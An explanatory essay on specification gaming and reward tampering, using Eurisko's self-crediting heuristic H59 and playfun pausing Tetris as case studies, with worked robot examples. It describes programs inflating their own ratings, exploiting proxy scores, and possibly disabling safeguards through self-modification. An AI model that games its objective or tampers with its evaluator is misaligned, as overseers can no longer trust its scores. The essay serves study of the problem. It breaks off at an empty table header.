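# Eurisko's self-crediting rule and the program that paused Tetris: two early cases of specification gaming

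## How a program can score well and still fail its designer

Specification gaming is scoring well on a stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. AI researchers also call it reward hacking. Two well-known cases happened before either name was common.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program of the same name that invented and rated its own rules of thumb. One of these rules, H59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat looked into why and found that whenever the program made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

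Thirty years later, *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Tom Murphy VII, 2013) presented playfun, a program that plays old Nintendo games by searching for button presses that raise a score. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, paused just before the piece that would have ended the game, and stayed paused.

Lenat wanted Eurisko to find useful rules, but one rule got a good rating by being credited for rules it hadn't produced. Murphy's program was meant to play Tetris competently, and it avoided a losing score by pausing the game.

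### Measures and what they stand for

An objective is the quantity that a designer builds a program to increase. Designers can rarely express what they want in a form that a computer can calculate, so the objective is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without putting the block on the blue one.

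The evaluator is the part of the system that computes the score, together with the records it reads. In practice it is a sensor, a log file or some lines of code, though diagrams tend to show it as an abstract box outside the program. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that even something as abstract as a board game's score has to exist somewhere physical, where a program might be able to reach it.

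Then something has to raise the score. A search tries many candidate actions and picks the one that scores best. Selection keeps the high scorers in a population of rules, designs or strategies and discards the low scorers. In reinforcement learning, the setting for most recent work on the subject, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards whatever brought more of it.

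All these methods optimize the proxy. Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of bleach. A cleaner who uses more bleach has ordinarily cleaned more, so bleach use looks like a fair proxy for cleaning. But a cleaner who is paid by the litre of bleach used can earn more by pouring it down the drain.

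Eurisko's case also involves credit assignment, the problem of deciding which parts of a system deserve credit for a result they produced together. Suppose a robot has three routines, for finding items, gripping them and driving. It earns 10 points and splits them equally among the routines named in a log, so each gets 3.33. If we add a fourth routine that only writes its own name in the log, each of the four gets 2.5. The robot works exactly as well as before, but the idle routine has the same rating as the three that did the work.

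### A cleaning robot in numbers

Amodei and colleagues use an imaginary office-cleaning robot throughout their paper, and a variant of it illustrates the main distinctions. Ten items lie on the floor of a room, and the designer wants the floor clear. The robot earns one point each time an item drops into its bin, and a counter on its own computer keeps the total. A shift lasts 60 minutes, and fetching an item from somewhere in the room takes three.

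A robot that does the job as intended is finished after half an hour, with 10 points.

A second robot fetches one item and puts it in the bin, then repeatedly tips it out and drops it back in. The first trip takes three minutes and earns one point. Each repeat takes one minute and earns another point, so the robot earns 57 more in the remaining 57 minutes. It ends the shift with 58 points and nine items still on the floor.

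A third robot opens the file that holds the counter and writes 9,999.

| What the robot does | Score | Deposits that took place | Items left on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects everything, then stops | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Spills one item and collects it again | 58 | 58 | 9 |
| Edits the counter | 9,999 | 0 | 10 |

The spilling robot made 58 deposits, and the counter correctly gave it one point for each. The proxy failed because the number of deposits is a poor measure of whether the floor is clear. This is the simplest form of specification gaming. When the other robot edits the counter, its score no longer matches the number of deposits. Raising a score by altering the evaluator, or the records it reads, is called reward tampering.

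Wireheading is an older name for when an agent takes control of its own reward signal, as the counter-editing robot would. The word goes back to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres repeatedly pressed a lever for stimulation and neglected food. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "wireheading" for interference with the code or output of the reward function. Its term "reward tampering" also covers an agent that corrupts the human feedback used to train that function, or the information that function receives.

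A bad result and a high score are not enough to tell gaming from tampering. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a "proxy gap" as the true value of an outcome minus its proxy score. If each item cleared counts as one unit of true value, the gap is 0 for the first robot, 1 − 58 = −57 for the spilling robot and 0 − 9,999 = −9,999 for the one that edits the counter. Both failures produce a large gap, but we can't identify the mechanism from its size, since the third robot could have written 58. We also need a record of what happened, which is in the middle column of the table. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a symptom alone is not enough to identify which form of Goodhart's law is at work.

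The right repair depends on how the robot gets its high score. Suppose the designer changes the rule to award, at the end of the shift, one point for every item that is no longer on the floor. The intended behaviour still scores 10 and the spilling robot drops to 1, but the third robot still writes 9,999 to the counter. If the designer instead keeps the old rule and moves the counter to a locked machine, the third robot scores nothing, but the spilling robot still scores 58.

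### Where different authors draw the lines

The vocabulary is less settled than the example suggests. Amodei and colleagues use reward hacking as the broad category and list six ways it can arise, including imperfect sensors, Goodhart's law, self-reinforcing feedback loops and wireheading. Their example of wireheading is a board-game program that tampers with the sensor counting the score.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish wireheading from ordinary reward hacking more sharply than Amodei and colleagues do. They argue that in ordinary reward hacking, the reward function measures what its designer built it to measure, but that is the wrong thing to measure, so the remedy is a better specification. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement, so the remedy is a design that prevents the agent from controlling its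 reward signal. Yet they too call wireheading a subset of reward hacking, so they differ from Amodei and colleagues more in emphasis than in classification. The robot example supports Africa and Ting's view of the remedies.

There is a sharper conflict between a DeepMind post and a paper by Everitt and colleagues. In the post, Krakovna and colleagues count avoiding reward tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming, which makes tampering part of the wider problem. In the 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues say that reward tampering excludes the "gaming" of a reward function. Three of the paper's four authors also signed the post.

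Other writers distinguish these terms differently, or barely distinguish them. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) describes reward tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming. Wang and colleagues list both terms as synonyms of reward hacking or as closely related to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies the case of the rats with electrodes as specification gaming, although wireheading gets its name from them.

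Some of this is loose usage, but some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a camera counts the items left on the floor by the robot under the improved rule, and the robot pulls a rug over them. This could be gaming, since the camera works perfectly and "no visible items" was a bad proxy. It could equally be what Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the input to the reward function, since the robot has cut off information the evaluator depends on. Amodei and colleagues discuss a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, and they place it under imperfect sensors rather than wireheading. The classification depends on whether the camera's view of the floor counts as part of the evaluator or part of the room. Nobody has a principled way to settle that in general, but for practical purposes it may be enough to ask which repair would work.

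### Why no wish to cheat is necessary

Words like "gaming" and "tampering" suggest a motive. Neither behaviour needs one.

Suppose the robot's software starts from 1,000 random sequences of movements. It scores them all, keeps the best 100, and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of those. Most of the first thousand score 0. In a few, the robot happens to bump into an item and drop it in the bin, for 1 point. In one of these, the arm then accidentally knocks the bin, the item rolls out, and the robot scoops it up again, for a total of 2 points. The software keeps that sequence and its copies, and a copy with two knocks scores 3. Many rounds later, the population may well consist of sequences that knock the bin, because adding a second knock changes a sequence less than adding a trip across the room to a second item. The process never represents the designer, the purpose of the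 bin, or the idea of a loophole.

Tampering can arise in the same way, but only if sequences can write to the counter file. A single random write of a large number then beats every sequence in the population that doesn't tamper.

Real programs behave like this. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Murphy ran into a simpler case while tuning playfun, which gave more weight to short button sequences that had raised the score. Some of the numbers in a game's memory increase on their own, so waiting usually looked like a small improvement. Sometimes the sequence "press no buttons" gained so much weight that playfun considered only plans that consisted of waiting, and Murphy had to cap the weights.

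*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) turns the rug problem into an experiment. The world is a grid of 25 squares, with dirt on four of them and a disposal bin on a fifth. A simulated robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it where it lies, and a sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, up to a maximum of 24. Osei first ran two hand-written strategies on 20 random layouts. Always covering scored 24.0 on average and always delivering scored 23.9, so the sensor did not reward delivering over covering. A learning agent trained on the sensor alone then reached 23 and delivered nothing. It learned to cover without being steered towards it, because covering takes one action, while a delivery takes a chain of them (go to the dirt, pick it up, go to the bin, put it down) that random exploration rarely completes.

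Osei then trained an agent with a penalty for covering dirt or for still holding some at the end. It also scored 23 on the sensor, making two deliveries and covering no dirt. But this agent also had longer training and 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Osei also put the loophole there on purpose and trained on a single layout. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a simple learner will settle into an easy loophole, but it doesn't show how common loopholes are.

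Africa and Ting give a short proof that, under certain assumptions, the highest-scoring policy tampers with its reward at every step. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that some tampering action is always available and always gives a reward of 1, and that honest work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is also less than 1. Tampering at every step is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). One step of honest work followed by the best possible future is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*, which is positive whatever the value of γ, so the highest-scoring policy always tampers. Few real systems offer a tampering action that is always available and always gives the full reward, and the proof does not show how likely a learner is to find the best policy. But it does not assume that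 the program desires anything. Everitt and colleagues write that finding such a policy may or may not require advanced causal reasoning, and they cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often comes before comprehension.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. For an algorithm designer, they add, it is even a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to satisfy the objective. They place the flipped Lego block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37, which startled human experts when the program AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol, at the other. They concede that they have no objective way to tell where a surprising solution falls on that spectrum.

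Some systems may still model the people or programs that grade them. Wang and colleagues argue that large language models can learn to treat the evaluator as an object separate from the task, and that this makes their reward hacking more strategic. This would be an additional ability that a population of bin-knockers doesn't need.

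## How Eurisko rated its own rules and how one rule took the credit

Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976, after his earlier program AM (Automated Mathematician) had stalled. AM started from elementary set theory and used a few hundred rules of thumb to build new concepts. It got as far as arithmetic and prime numbers, then started producing concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. The journalist Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM's share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat decided that rules written for sets worked poorly in number theory, and that a program would have to find new rules as well as new concepts.

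He called these rules heuristics. In Eurisko, a heuristic is an if-then rule that the program can run, rate and rewrite.

### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko stored its knowledge in units, each made up of labelled entries called slots. Lenat prints the unit for EnergyGun, a spaceship weapon from a war game called Traveller. Some of its slots list the categories the weapon belongs to, and another points to a second unit with the odds of hitting a target. The MyCreator slot contains "DLenat" because Lenat typed the unit in himself, on 4 June 1981. If a heuristic had made the unit, the slot would have contained that heuristic's name.

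The prefix "My" marks information about the unit as a piece of data. A slot called Creator, without the prefix, would have named the inventor of the energy gun. EnergyGun also had two ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 1000. MyWorth measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko, for example in suggesting analogies without wasting much computer time, while Worth measured how useful energy guns were on a ship.

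Worth and MyWorth both started at 500. Eurisko spent some time comparing energy guns with other weapons and found little of interest, so MyWorth dropped to 400. Meanwhile, dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to energy guns. Soon almost every ship had that much armour, the ships with energy guns kept losing, and Worth dropped to 100.

Eurisko could rate a weapon by the results of battles. A heuristic was harder to rate because its value depends on the results it leads to, so the program needed a record of which rule led to which result.

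### How a rule got its turn

Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop picked a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes or occasionally days of computing time. Each topic had an agenda of tasks, and each task had a priority and a list of reasons for doing it. The middle loop took the top task, such as finding examples of prime palindromes, and rechecked its reasons. If they were out of date and the task's priority fell below that of the next one, the task went back into the list. The inner loop then gathered the heuristics that might help and ran the ones whose conditions held. After each round, the program recorded what had happened, including the time used and any new units.

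Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred heuristics with a higher Worth. It also used Worth to set the priority of tasks. When the heuristic H1 proposed work on another unit, the new task's priority was the average of the two units' Worths. In a log saved on 20 March 1981 (Lenat 1981), H1 had a Worth of 713 and the heuristic H5 had a Worth of 706, and a task that H1 proposed for H5 had a priority of 709.

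In the same log, the heuristic H2 looks for units that keep producing things that go unused, and deletes them once their Worth is 175 or less.

### Rules that rewrote rules

Every heuristic was a unit with slots, so any heuristic that worked on units could also work on other heuristics or on itself. For example, one rule was to generalize any operator that had often succeeded, and it applied to rules as well as to operations on sets.

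At first, blind changes to the heuristics produced almost nothing of value. Lenat had given each heuristic one large IF slot and one large THEN slot, some with over a page of code. A blind change to that much code nearly always breaks it. Over six years he split these blocks into many specialized slots, later with Eurisko's help. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the same kinds of change began to produce workable rules.

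Lenat describes one such change in detail. Eurisko had used a heuristic called H12 often, so it set out to generalize it. H12's first, quick test of relevance joined several conditions with AND, and Eurisko made a copy that joined them with OR. The copy passed the quick test far more often but was actually relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the IF slot of a heuristic. Most were likely to be wrong or too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and tracked how well it worked. It eventually kept the first one and a variant of the second.

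Here the ratings did what Lenat wanted. A bad rule disappeared because it performed badly, and the program learned something from it.

### H59

H59, the self-crediting rule, was one of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, and it soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but when he examined the rule he couldn't see what was so good about it. He didn't find the reason until he monitored the rule as it ran and saw that it was adding its name to new conjectures with a high Worth. Eurisko then rated H59 as if it had helped make them. This was reward tampering, because the rule altered the records used to rate it.

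Lenat doesn't give the formula that turned credit into Worth, so these numbers are invented. Suppose H59 and three rules credited only for their own discoveries all start the night with a Worth of 500, and each good conjecture earns 10 points. Every rule listed as a discoverer might get all 10 points, or the listed rules might split them.

| Rule | Good conjectures it made | Good conjectures that list it | Rating with 10 points each | Rating with 10 points shared |
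|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 700 | 600 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 650 | 575 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 600 | 550 |
| H59 | 0 | 45 | 950 | 725 |

H59 ends up with the most points whether or not the rules share them, because it collects points from all three of the other rules. If the rules do share the points, the other three also gain only half as much.

Lenat doesn't name the slot H59 wrote to, so we can't be certain which it was. Johnson, who interviewed him, says it was MyCreator. That may be right, but Lenat describes MyCreator as naming whoever first made the unit, which fits poorly with a list of several discoverers. The log of 20 March has two better candidates, "CreditTo" and "Creditors". Its tasks have CreditTo lists, often with more than one rule, and H2 looks up the Creditors of each new unit before deciding what to delete.

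Lenat saw that he couldn't reliably prevent this by adding code to remove a rule's name from the list when the rule had no part in the conjecture. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. Eurisko was constantly trying out changes to its own code, and if one of them happened to disable the check, rules could again raise their ratings by crediting themselves. The problem wouldn't be visible in the ratings, since H59's rating had looked excellent.

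He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This was a retreat from his original design. Elsewhere in the paper he argues that a program does not need to separate rules about rules from ordinary rules, and that being able to use the same heuristics on both is an advantage.

Lenat doesn't describe what the protected code did or how well it worked. Protecting only the rating formula would not have been enough, because H59 changed the list that the formula used, not the formula itself. The protected code would also have had to control which rules could change that list, or compare the list with a separate record of which rules had run.

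### A rule against machine-made rules

Lenat thought the second bug was even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem.

This was luck. If the program had worked through its heuristics in a different order, it could have lost every useful rule it had found before it reached the one responsible. That rule was dangerous even without a false rating because it had the ordinary power to delete other rules, as H2 did.

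### The loopholes that Lenat wanted

Eurisko's best-known success came from exploiting badly written rules, which in this case was the aim. In the Traveller tournament, each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship had about 50 parameters, governed by more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat, who had never played the game, typed in 146 units describing it. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winner and loser into new design rules.

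Lenat started Eurisko with a fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had calculated that roughly this kind of fleet was the best possible, and most of the other entrants brought something similar. Eurisko gradually moved towards a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost five. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and Eurisko had 46.

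Eurisko found other designs by accident. In one simulation, a lifeboat was the only survivor of its fleet, and the other side couldn't hit it, round after round. Eurisko added a tiny, agile ship like this to the fleet, and then a slow ship whose one weapon was just accurate enough to destroy an enemy's lifeboat. In the final of the 1981 tournament, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, it could leave the unhittable ship at the front, withdraw and repair all the others, and start again, as many times as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

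The crew rule shows how little this had to do with real naval warfare. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Lenat calls the discoveries loopholes and says his aim was to win the tournament, not to advance naval strategy. The objective he gave the program, winning under the published rules, was therefore very close to what he wanted. The organizers had a different aim, and they banned repairs and made other changes for 1982. Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armour. Johnson quotes Lenat as saying that the organizers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

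Eurisko found the lifeboat and H59 through the same kind of search. Lenat wanted to win a game, so he welcomed the lifeboat, but he had to stop H59 because he wanted to know which of his rules were good.

### How much of the judging Lenat did

Lenat left Eurisko running overnight on one or more Xerox computers and went through the results each morning. He removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the Traveller win and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

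A heuristic that survived for weeks had passed Lenat's inspection many times, so its Worth partly reflected his opinion. His inspections also make it hard to know how far Eurisko could have got unaided, particularly as he sometimes caught flawed rules that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time.

Eurisko's record in mathematics is more modest. In about 500 hours it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and a person later agreed. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics. Lenat writes that "sadly" none of them was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory, and suggests that people had already explored the field too thoroughly.

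### What the surviving files confirm

The story of H59 depends on Lenat's own account, a single paragraph that gives neither the rule's code nor a date. Johnson's version also draws on Lenat. The 1981 Traveller win is somewhat better supported, because Lenat cites a report in a Traveller journal that lists the whole winning fleet.

For decades, outsiders could not check the program itself. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by a Lisp programmer called White_Flame, recounts that Lenat guarded Eurisko's source code closely and in later years said he had no copy. In November 2023, White_Flame searched for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis and found AM, Eurisko and Traveller files in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford computer files. A password had protected them until Lenat's death. Another user has since got the program running again on Medley Interlisp, a revived version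 of the programming environment Lenat used.

The archive also holds logs of Eurisko running in March 1981. H59 does not appear in the 20 March log, which covers 400 tasks, but the log shows that two of the conditions for H59 were in place. Heuristics used their own code to fill in the credit lists, and Eurisko made random edits to that code.

One of these edits sent credit to the wrong rule. H1 was a heuristic that proposed more specialized versions of things that sometimes worked, and Eurisko used it on H1 itself 42 times. Each resulting copy normally credited its proposals to itself, so H1-5 would write "H1-5" on the list. But when Eurisko made H1-11, a random change left the name H1-2 in the line that assigns credit. Later in the log, the copies propose work on H5 in numerical order, and H1-2 gets the credit where H1-11 should appear.

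This accident favoured a different rule, and H59 went further by putting its own name on conjectures that other rules had made. Still, it makes Lenat's account much easier to believe. If a random edit could change which rule was credited, a small further change could produce a rule that credited itself for other rules' work.

H59 dates from the spring of 1981 if Lenat numbered his heuristics in order. On 20 March the plainly numbered ones stopped at H12, and around June, when he set up the Traveller units, he added H61, H62 and H63. A spring date doesn't quite fit his description of H59 as one of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesized, because the program had already made dozens by then. Perhaps he was counting only the ones that looked worth keeping.

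The logs show other weaknesses in the ratings. Eurisko could directly edit the Worth of a new copy, although every such edit on 20 March lowered the number. It also made variants of the Worth slot, and then a copy of H1 that stored its conjectures' ratings in one of them. H1's Worth rose from 705 to 713 while its main visible output was near-copies of itself. The log doesn't record why the Worth increased.

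In a log from four days later, Lenat (1981) recorded how such copies could raise a task's priority. A task to specialize H1, with one reason behind it, had a priority of 709. When H1 and its copies all recommended specializing H5, Eurisko merged the recommendations into one task with 16 reasons and a priority of 1000, the maximum. It had apparently counted near-identical rules as independent support. A log from 29 March shows the program comparing new units with existing ones and marking duplicates for destruction (Lenat, 1981).

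Now that the program runs again, people can study how it calculated Worth without relying on the paper. Finding H59 by running it would be harder, because Eurisko's edits were random and Lenat stepped in every morning. A new run could go on for a long time without producing the same rule.

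## How playfun chose its moves and why it paused Tetris

Murphy put his code online along with the paper, whereas outsiders waited decades to see Eurisko's. The paper came out on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference at Carnegie Mellon University. It appears last in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013* (2013), in a track called "Time Travel, Space Travel, and Other Fun Games for Children". Although the paper has plenty of jokes, it includes the disclaimer "This work is 100% real" for the conference's usual audience.

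The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Games usually keep important facts in fixed places in this memory. In Super Mario Bros., for example, one byte holds the number of lives and two others hold the current world and level. Murphy ran the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator can save the state of a game and return to it later. The same button presses from the same state always have the same result.

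playfun got its objective from a second program, learnfun, which inferred it from a recording of a person playing.

### What learnfun took from a recording

Murphy recorded himself playing each game briefly. His recording of Super Mario Bros. was 4,000 frames long, or a little over a minute at 60 frames a second. learnfun read only the game's memory, not the picture or sound, starting from the first button press. Murphy designed it on the assumption that winning always means some value in memory goes up.

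A single byte often can't capture progress. When Mario moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1, he has made progress, but the level number drops from 4 to 1. A lexicographic ordering solves this by ordering values the way a dictionary orders words. It compares the worlds first, and the levels only if the worlds are the same, so (2, 1) comes after (1, 4).

An ordering can be much longer than two bytes and can combine unrelated bytes. One that learnfun found for Super Mario Bros. has 43 bytes. To build an ordering, learnfun started with an empty list and added qualifying memory locations at random until no more qualified. A location qualified only if adding it never made the ordering go down from one frame to the next, and if its own value went up at least once while all the earlier locations in the list stayed the same.

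Few useful values rise throughout a game. Mario's horizontal position, for example, falls when he walks backwards, as he sometimes must to get around an obstacle. So learnfun built 50 orderings from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and others from samples such as every hundredth frame. Each ordering became a separate objective with its own weight.

To set the weight, learnfun listed every value that the ordering took during the recording, sorted the list and removed duplicates. The value fraction of a frame is the position of its value in this list, counting from zero, divided by the length of the list. If a recording runs from World 1-1 through 1-4 to 2-1, the list has five entries, with value fractions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The weight is the final value fraction minus the initial one, here 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The weight approaches 1 as the list gets longer. An ordering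 that ends lower than it started gets a weight of zero.

While writing the paper, Murphy found that his code wasn't subtracting the initial value, so an ordering could get a high weight just by starting high. Correcting this one line improved the play far more than the weeks he had spent adjusting the search.

Even the corrected formula has a weakness. A counter that goes up by one every frame is almost a perfect objective, because it starts at its lowest value and ends at its highest however well or badly the person plays. A single byte wraps around to zero after 256 frames, about four seconds, but an ordering can join two bytes into a longer counter. Murphy's graph of the objectives for Tetris has several lines that climb smoothly from beginning to end, which he thinks are frame counters. Data Crystal's map of the game's memory, *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map*, does list a frame counter.

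In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a discussion among people who make computer-assisted speedruns, Patashu proposed gradually reducing the weight of any value that rises no matter how the game is played. But Patashu noted that such a value does carry information if it stops rising while the character is dying.

### How playfun picked the next ten frames

The NES controller has eight buttons, so there are 256 possible combinations on every frame. When Murphy had the program try all of them and keep the best, Mario at most twitched in place, because a single frame of input rarely changes anything important by the next frame.

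He therefore had learnfun cut the recorded button presses into chunks of ten frames, which he called motifs. Each lasted a sixth of a second, and the ones the player used most often got the most weight. playfun strung motifs together into 40 candidate plans, or "futures", of 50 to 800 frames, the longest covering about 13 seconds of play.

playfun used the first ten frames of each of its 40 futures as a candidate for the next move. It tried each candidate from the current state of the game, then played out all 40 futures after it and compared the memory at the end with the memory at the start. Choosing a sixth of a second of play therefore took 1,600 trials. Even on a fast desktop computer, an hour of computing produced only about 16 seconds of the game.

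playfun then committed to the candidate with the highest "optimistic" score. This score counts increases in the objectives and ignores decreases, so it can't be negative. Each future also had a total that included the decreases, but playfun used it only to decide which futures to keep. After every move it discarded the five worst, replaced another seven with altered copies of the best one, and added new motifs to the end of any that had become too short.

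An early version gave more weight to bad outcomes by running several random futures from each state and including the lowest result in the score. With this scoring, Mario jumped cleanly over enemies but hesitated in front of medium-sized pits. Murphy decided that the worst case was the wrong measure, because a player who knows a good way to continue doesn't have to take a bad one.

In the final version, playfun therefore doesn't penalize losing when it chooses a move. Losing matters only because it removes increases that would otherwise have counted. When a death removed very little, playfun often didn't avoid it. After finally getting through World 1-2, Mario jumped into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy thinks this may have been the best available future, since Mario went back only one screen and the objective didn't include lives.

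The length of the futures matters for the same reason. When Mario dies, the game's memory hardly changes until the game puts him back at a checkpoint, so a future that stops before then shows almost no sign that anything has gone wrong. Murphy disliked setting the maximum length by hand because doing so gave the program knowledge about the game.

### The Tetris run

playfun had trouble with Tetris before the first piece fell. It kept opening the menu and going back to the title screen, and took several seconds to start a game. Then it stacked the pieces in a way that Murphy calls "worse than random". His explanation is that placing a piece earns a few points, so the program gained by placing pieces quickly instead of fitting them together.

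According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a piece that lands without completing a line earns a few points only if the player holds the Down button to make it fall faster. On the lowest level, completing one line is worth 40 points and completing four at once is worth 1,200.

These larger rewards may have made little difference to playfun. The scoring methods that Murphy spells out count only whether an objective rises, not by how much. A few points for holding Down could then count as much as 1,200 for four lines, and a random search finds those few points far more easily. Data Crystal also lists counters for the number of pieces dealt, which go up no matter where the pieces land. learnfun may have chosen some of these, though Murphy doesn't say which bytes it used for Tetris.

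As the screen filled, playfun briefly played a little more sensibly. Murphy suggests this was because some of the futures it considered now reached the end of the game. It never completed a line. In this version of Tetris, the game ends when a new piece appears on top of squares that are already full and locks there. Playfun paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it.

Murphy writes, "Truly, the only winning move is not to play." The line comes from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer simulates one nuclear war after another and finds that nobody can win.

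In *Learnfun & Playfun*, the instructions he wrote for the software under the name Tom 7 (2013), Murphy says that playfun "will run forever", so the game stayed paused until he stopped the program. Playfun compared its candidates again every ten frames and each time chose one that left the game paused.

### Why a pause could score higher than playing on

To see how this could happen, suppose learnfun has found two objectives, a clock weighted 0.9 and the game's score weighted 0.6, and playfun has four futures instead of 40. For each future, playfun adds the weights of the objectives that are higher at the end than at the start.

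The clock keeps running during a pause, but the score does not change. Losing sets both below where they started. None of the futures includes pressing START again after a pause.

| Invented situation | Total for continuing | Total for pausing |
|---|---|---|
| There is plenty of room, and all four futures survive | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Three of the four futures lose | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Three lose, but losing doesn't set the clock back | 4.2 | 3.6 |
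| Three lose, and there is no clock among the objectives | 0.6 | 0 |

When the board has plenty of room, continuing raises both objectives in all four futures, for a score of 4 × 1.5 = 6.0. Pausing raises only the clock and scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so playfun keeps playing. Near the end of the game, continuing helps in only one future and scores 1.5, so playfun pauses, which still scores 3.6.

Adding a penalty for losing would not stop playfun from pausing. If it subtracted 1.5 for each of the three lost games, continuing would total −3.0 and pausing would still total 3.6.

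The clock alone doesn't explain the pause either. If it keeps running after a loss, it adds the same amount whether playfun pauses or continues, and the few points from the surviving future make continuing better. Patashu noticed this difficulty. For pausing to score higher, the end of the game has to interrupt or reverse something that would have kept rising during the pause.

It isn't clear whether that happened in Tetris. Data Crystal's memory map lists the frame counter together with a second byte that returns to 0 when the title screen appears. If a future ran from the lost game back to that screen, the combined count could end lower than it began. But the map doesn't show whether the counter runs while the game is paused.

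Three conditions probably had to hold for playfun to pause Tetris. First, playfun could pause only because START was among its motifs. Tetris has several menus, so Murphy had to press START again after the first button press, which is where learnfun starts reading. Second, some of the objectives had to keep rising during a pause and stop or fall when the game ended. Third, the end of the game had to lie within the futures playfun tested, or continuing to play would have scored as well as before.

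Murphy observed the pause but didn't test any explanation for it. The closest he comes to explaining it is a remark about another game, Bubble Bobble, where he says paused states "probably look like modest progress" because values such as the position in the music keep advancing. Someone could test this for Tetris by removing the suspected counters from the objectives and seeing whether playfun still paused. Murphy reports only one run of Tetris. Since START was among the motifs, playfun could have pressed it at that moment by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for why the game stayed paused.

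In *Wireheading :)*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that playfun would still have paused before losing even if it had searched far enough ahead to complete lines. That seems right for any game that reaches the same position. A better search would delay that position, but the comparison between pausing and continuing would be the same once it came. The discussion's title is less apt, because pausing was specification gaming rather than tampering. The program didn't alter its objectives or their weights, and if the counters rose, it was because time really was passing.

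### Bubble Bobble and the other games

In Bubble Bobble, the player controls a small dinosaur that traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. playfun wasted its first few lives. After each death the dinosaur soon reappeared in its corner, and Murphy thinks playfun treated dying as a quick way to get there. On the last life, when another death would have ended the game, playfun played carefully and sometimes paused.

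One of these pauses lasted about 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds. playfun then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. The pause covered about 100 rounds of search, and with Murphy's settings playfun replaced 12 of its 40 futures in every round. It therefore had roughly 1,200 chances to find a better plan while the monsters stood still.

The Tetris pause gave playfun the same opportunity, but there may have been no escape to find. A reader in *Wireheading :)* pointed out that playfun was trapped in Tetris but not in Bubble Bobble. playfun could also go back several hundred frames and try to improve its earlier moves, but that is only a few seconds of play, probably too little to repair a stack that had been bad from the start.

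Murphy tried seven games, all with the settings he had developed for Super Mario Bros.

| Game | How far playfun got | Pausing reported? |
|---|---|---|
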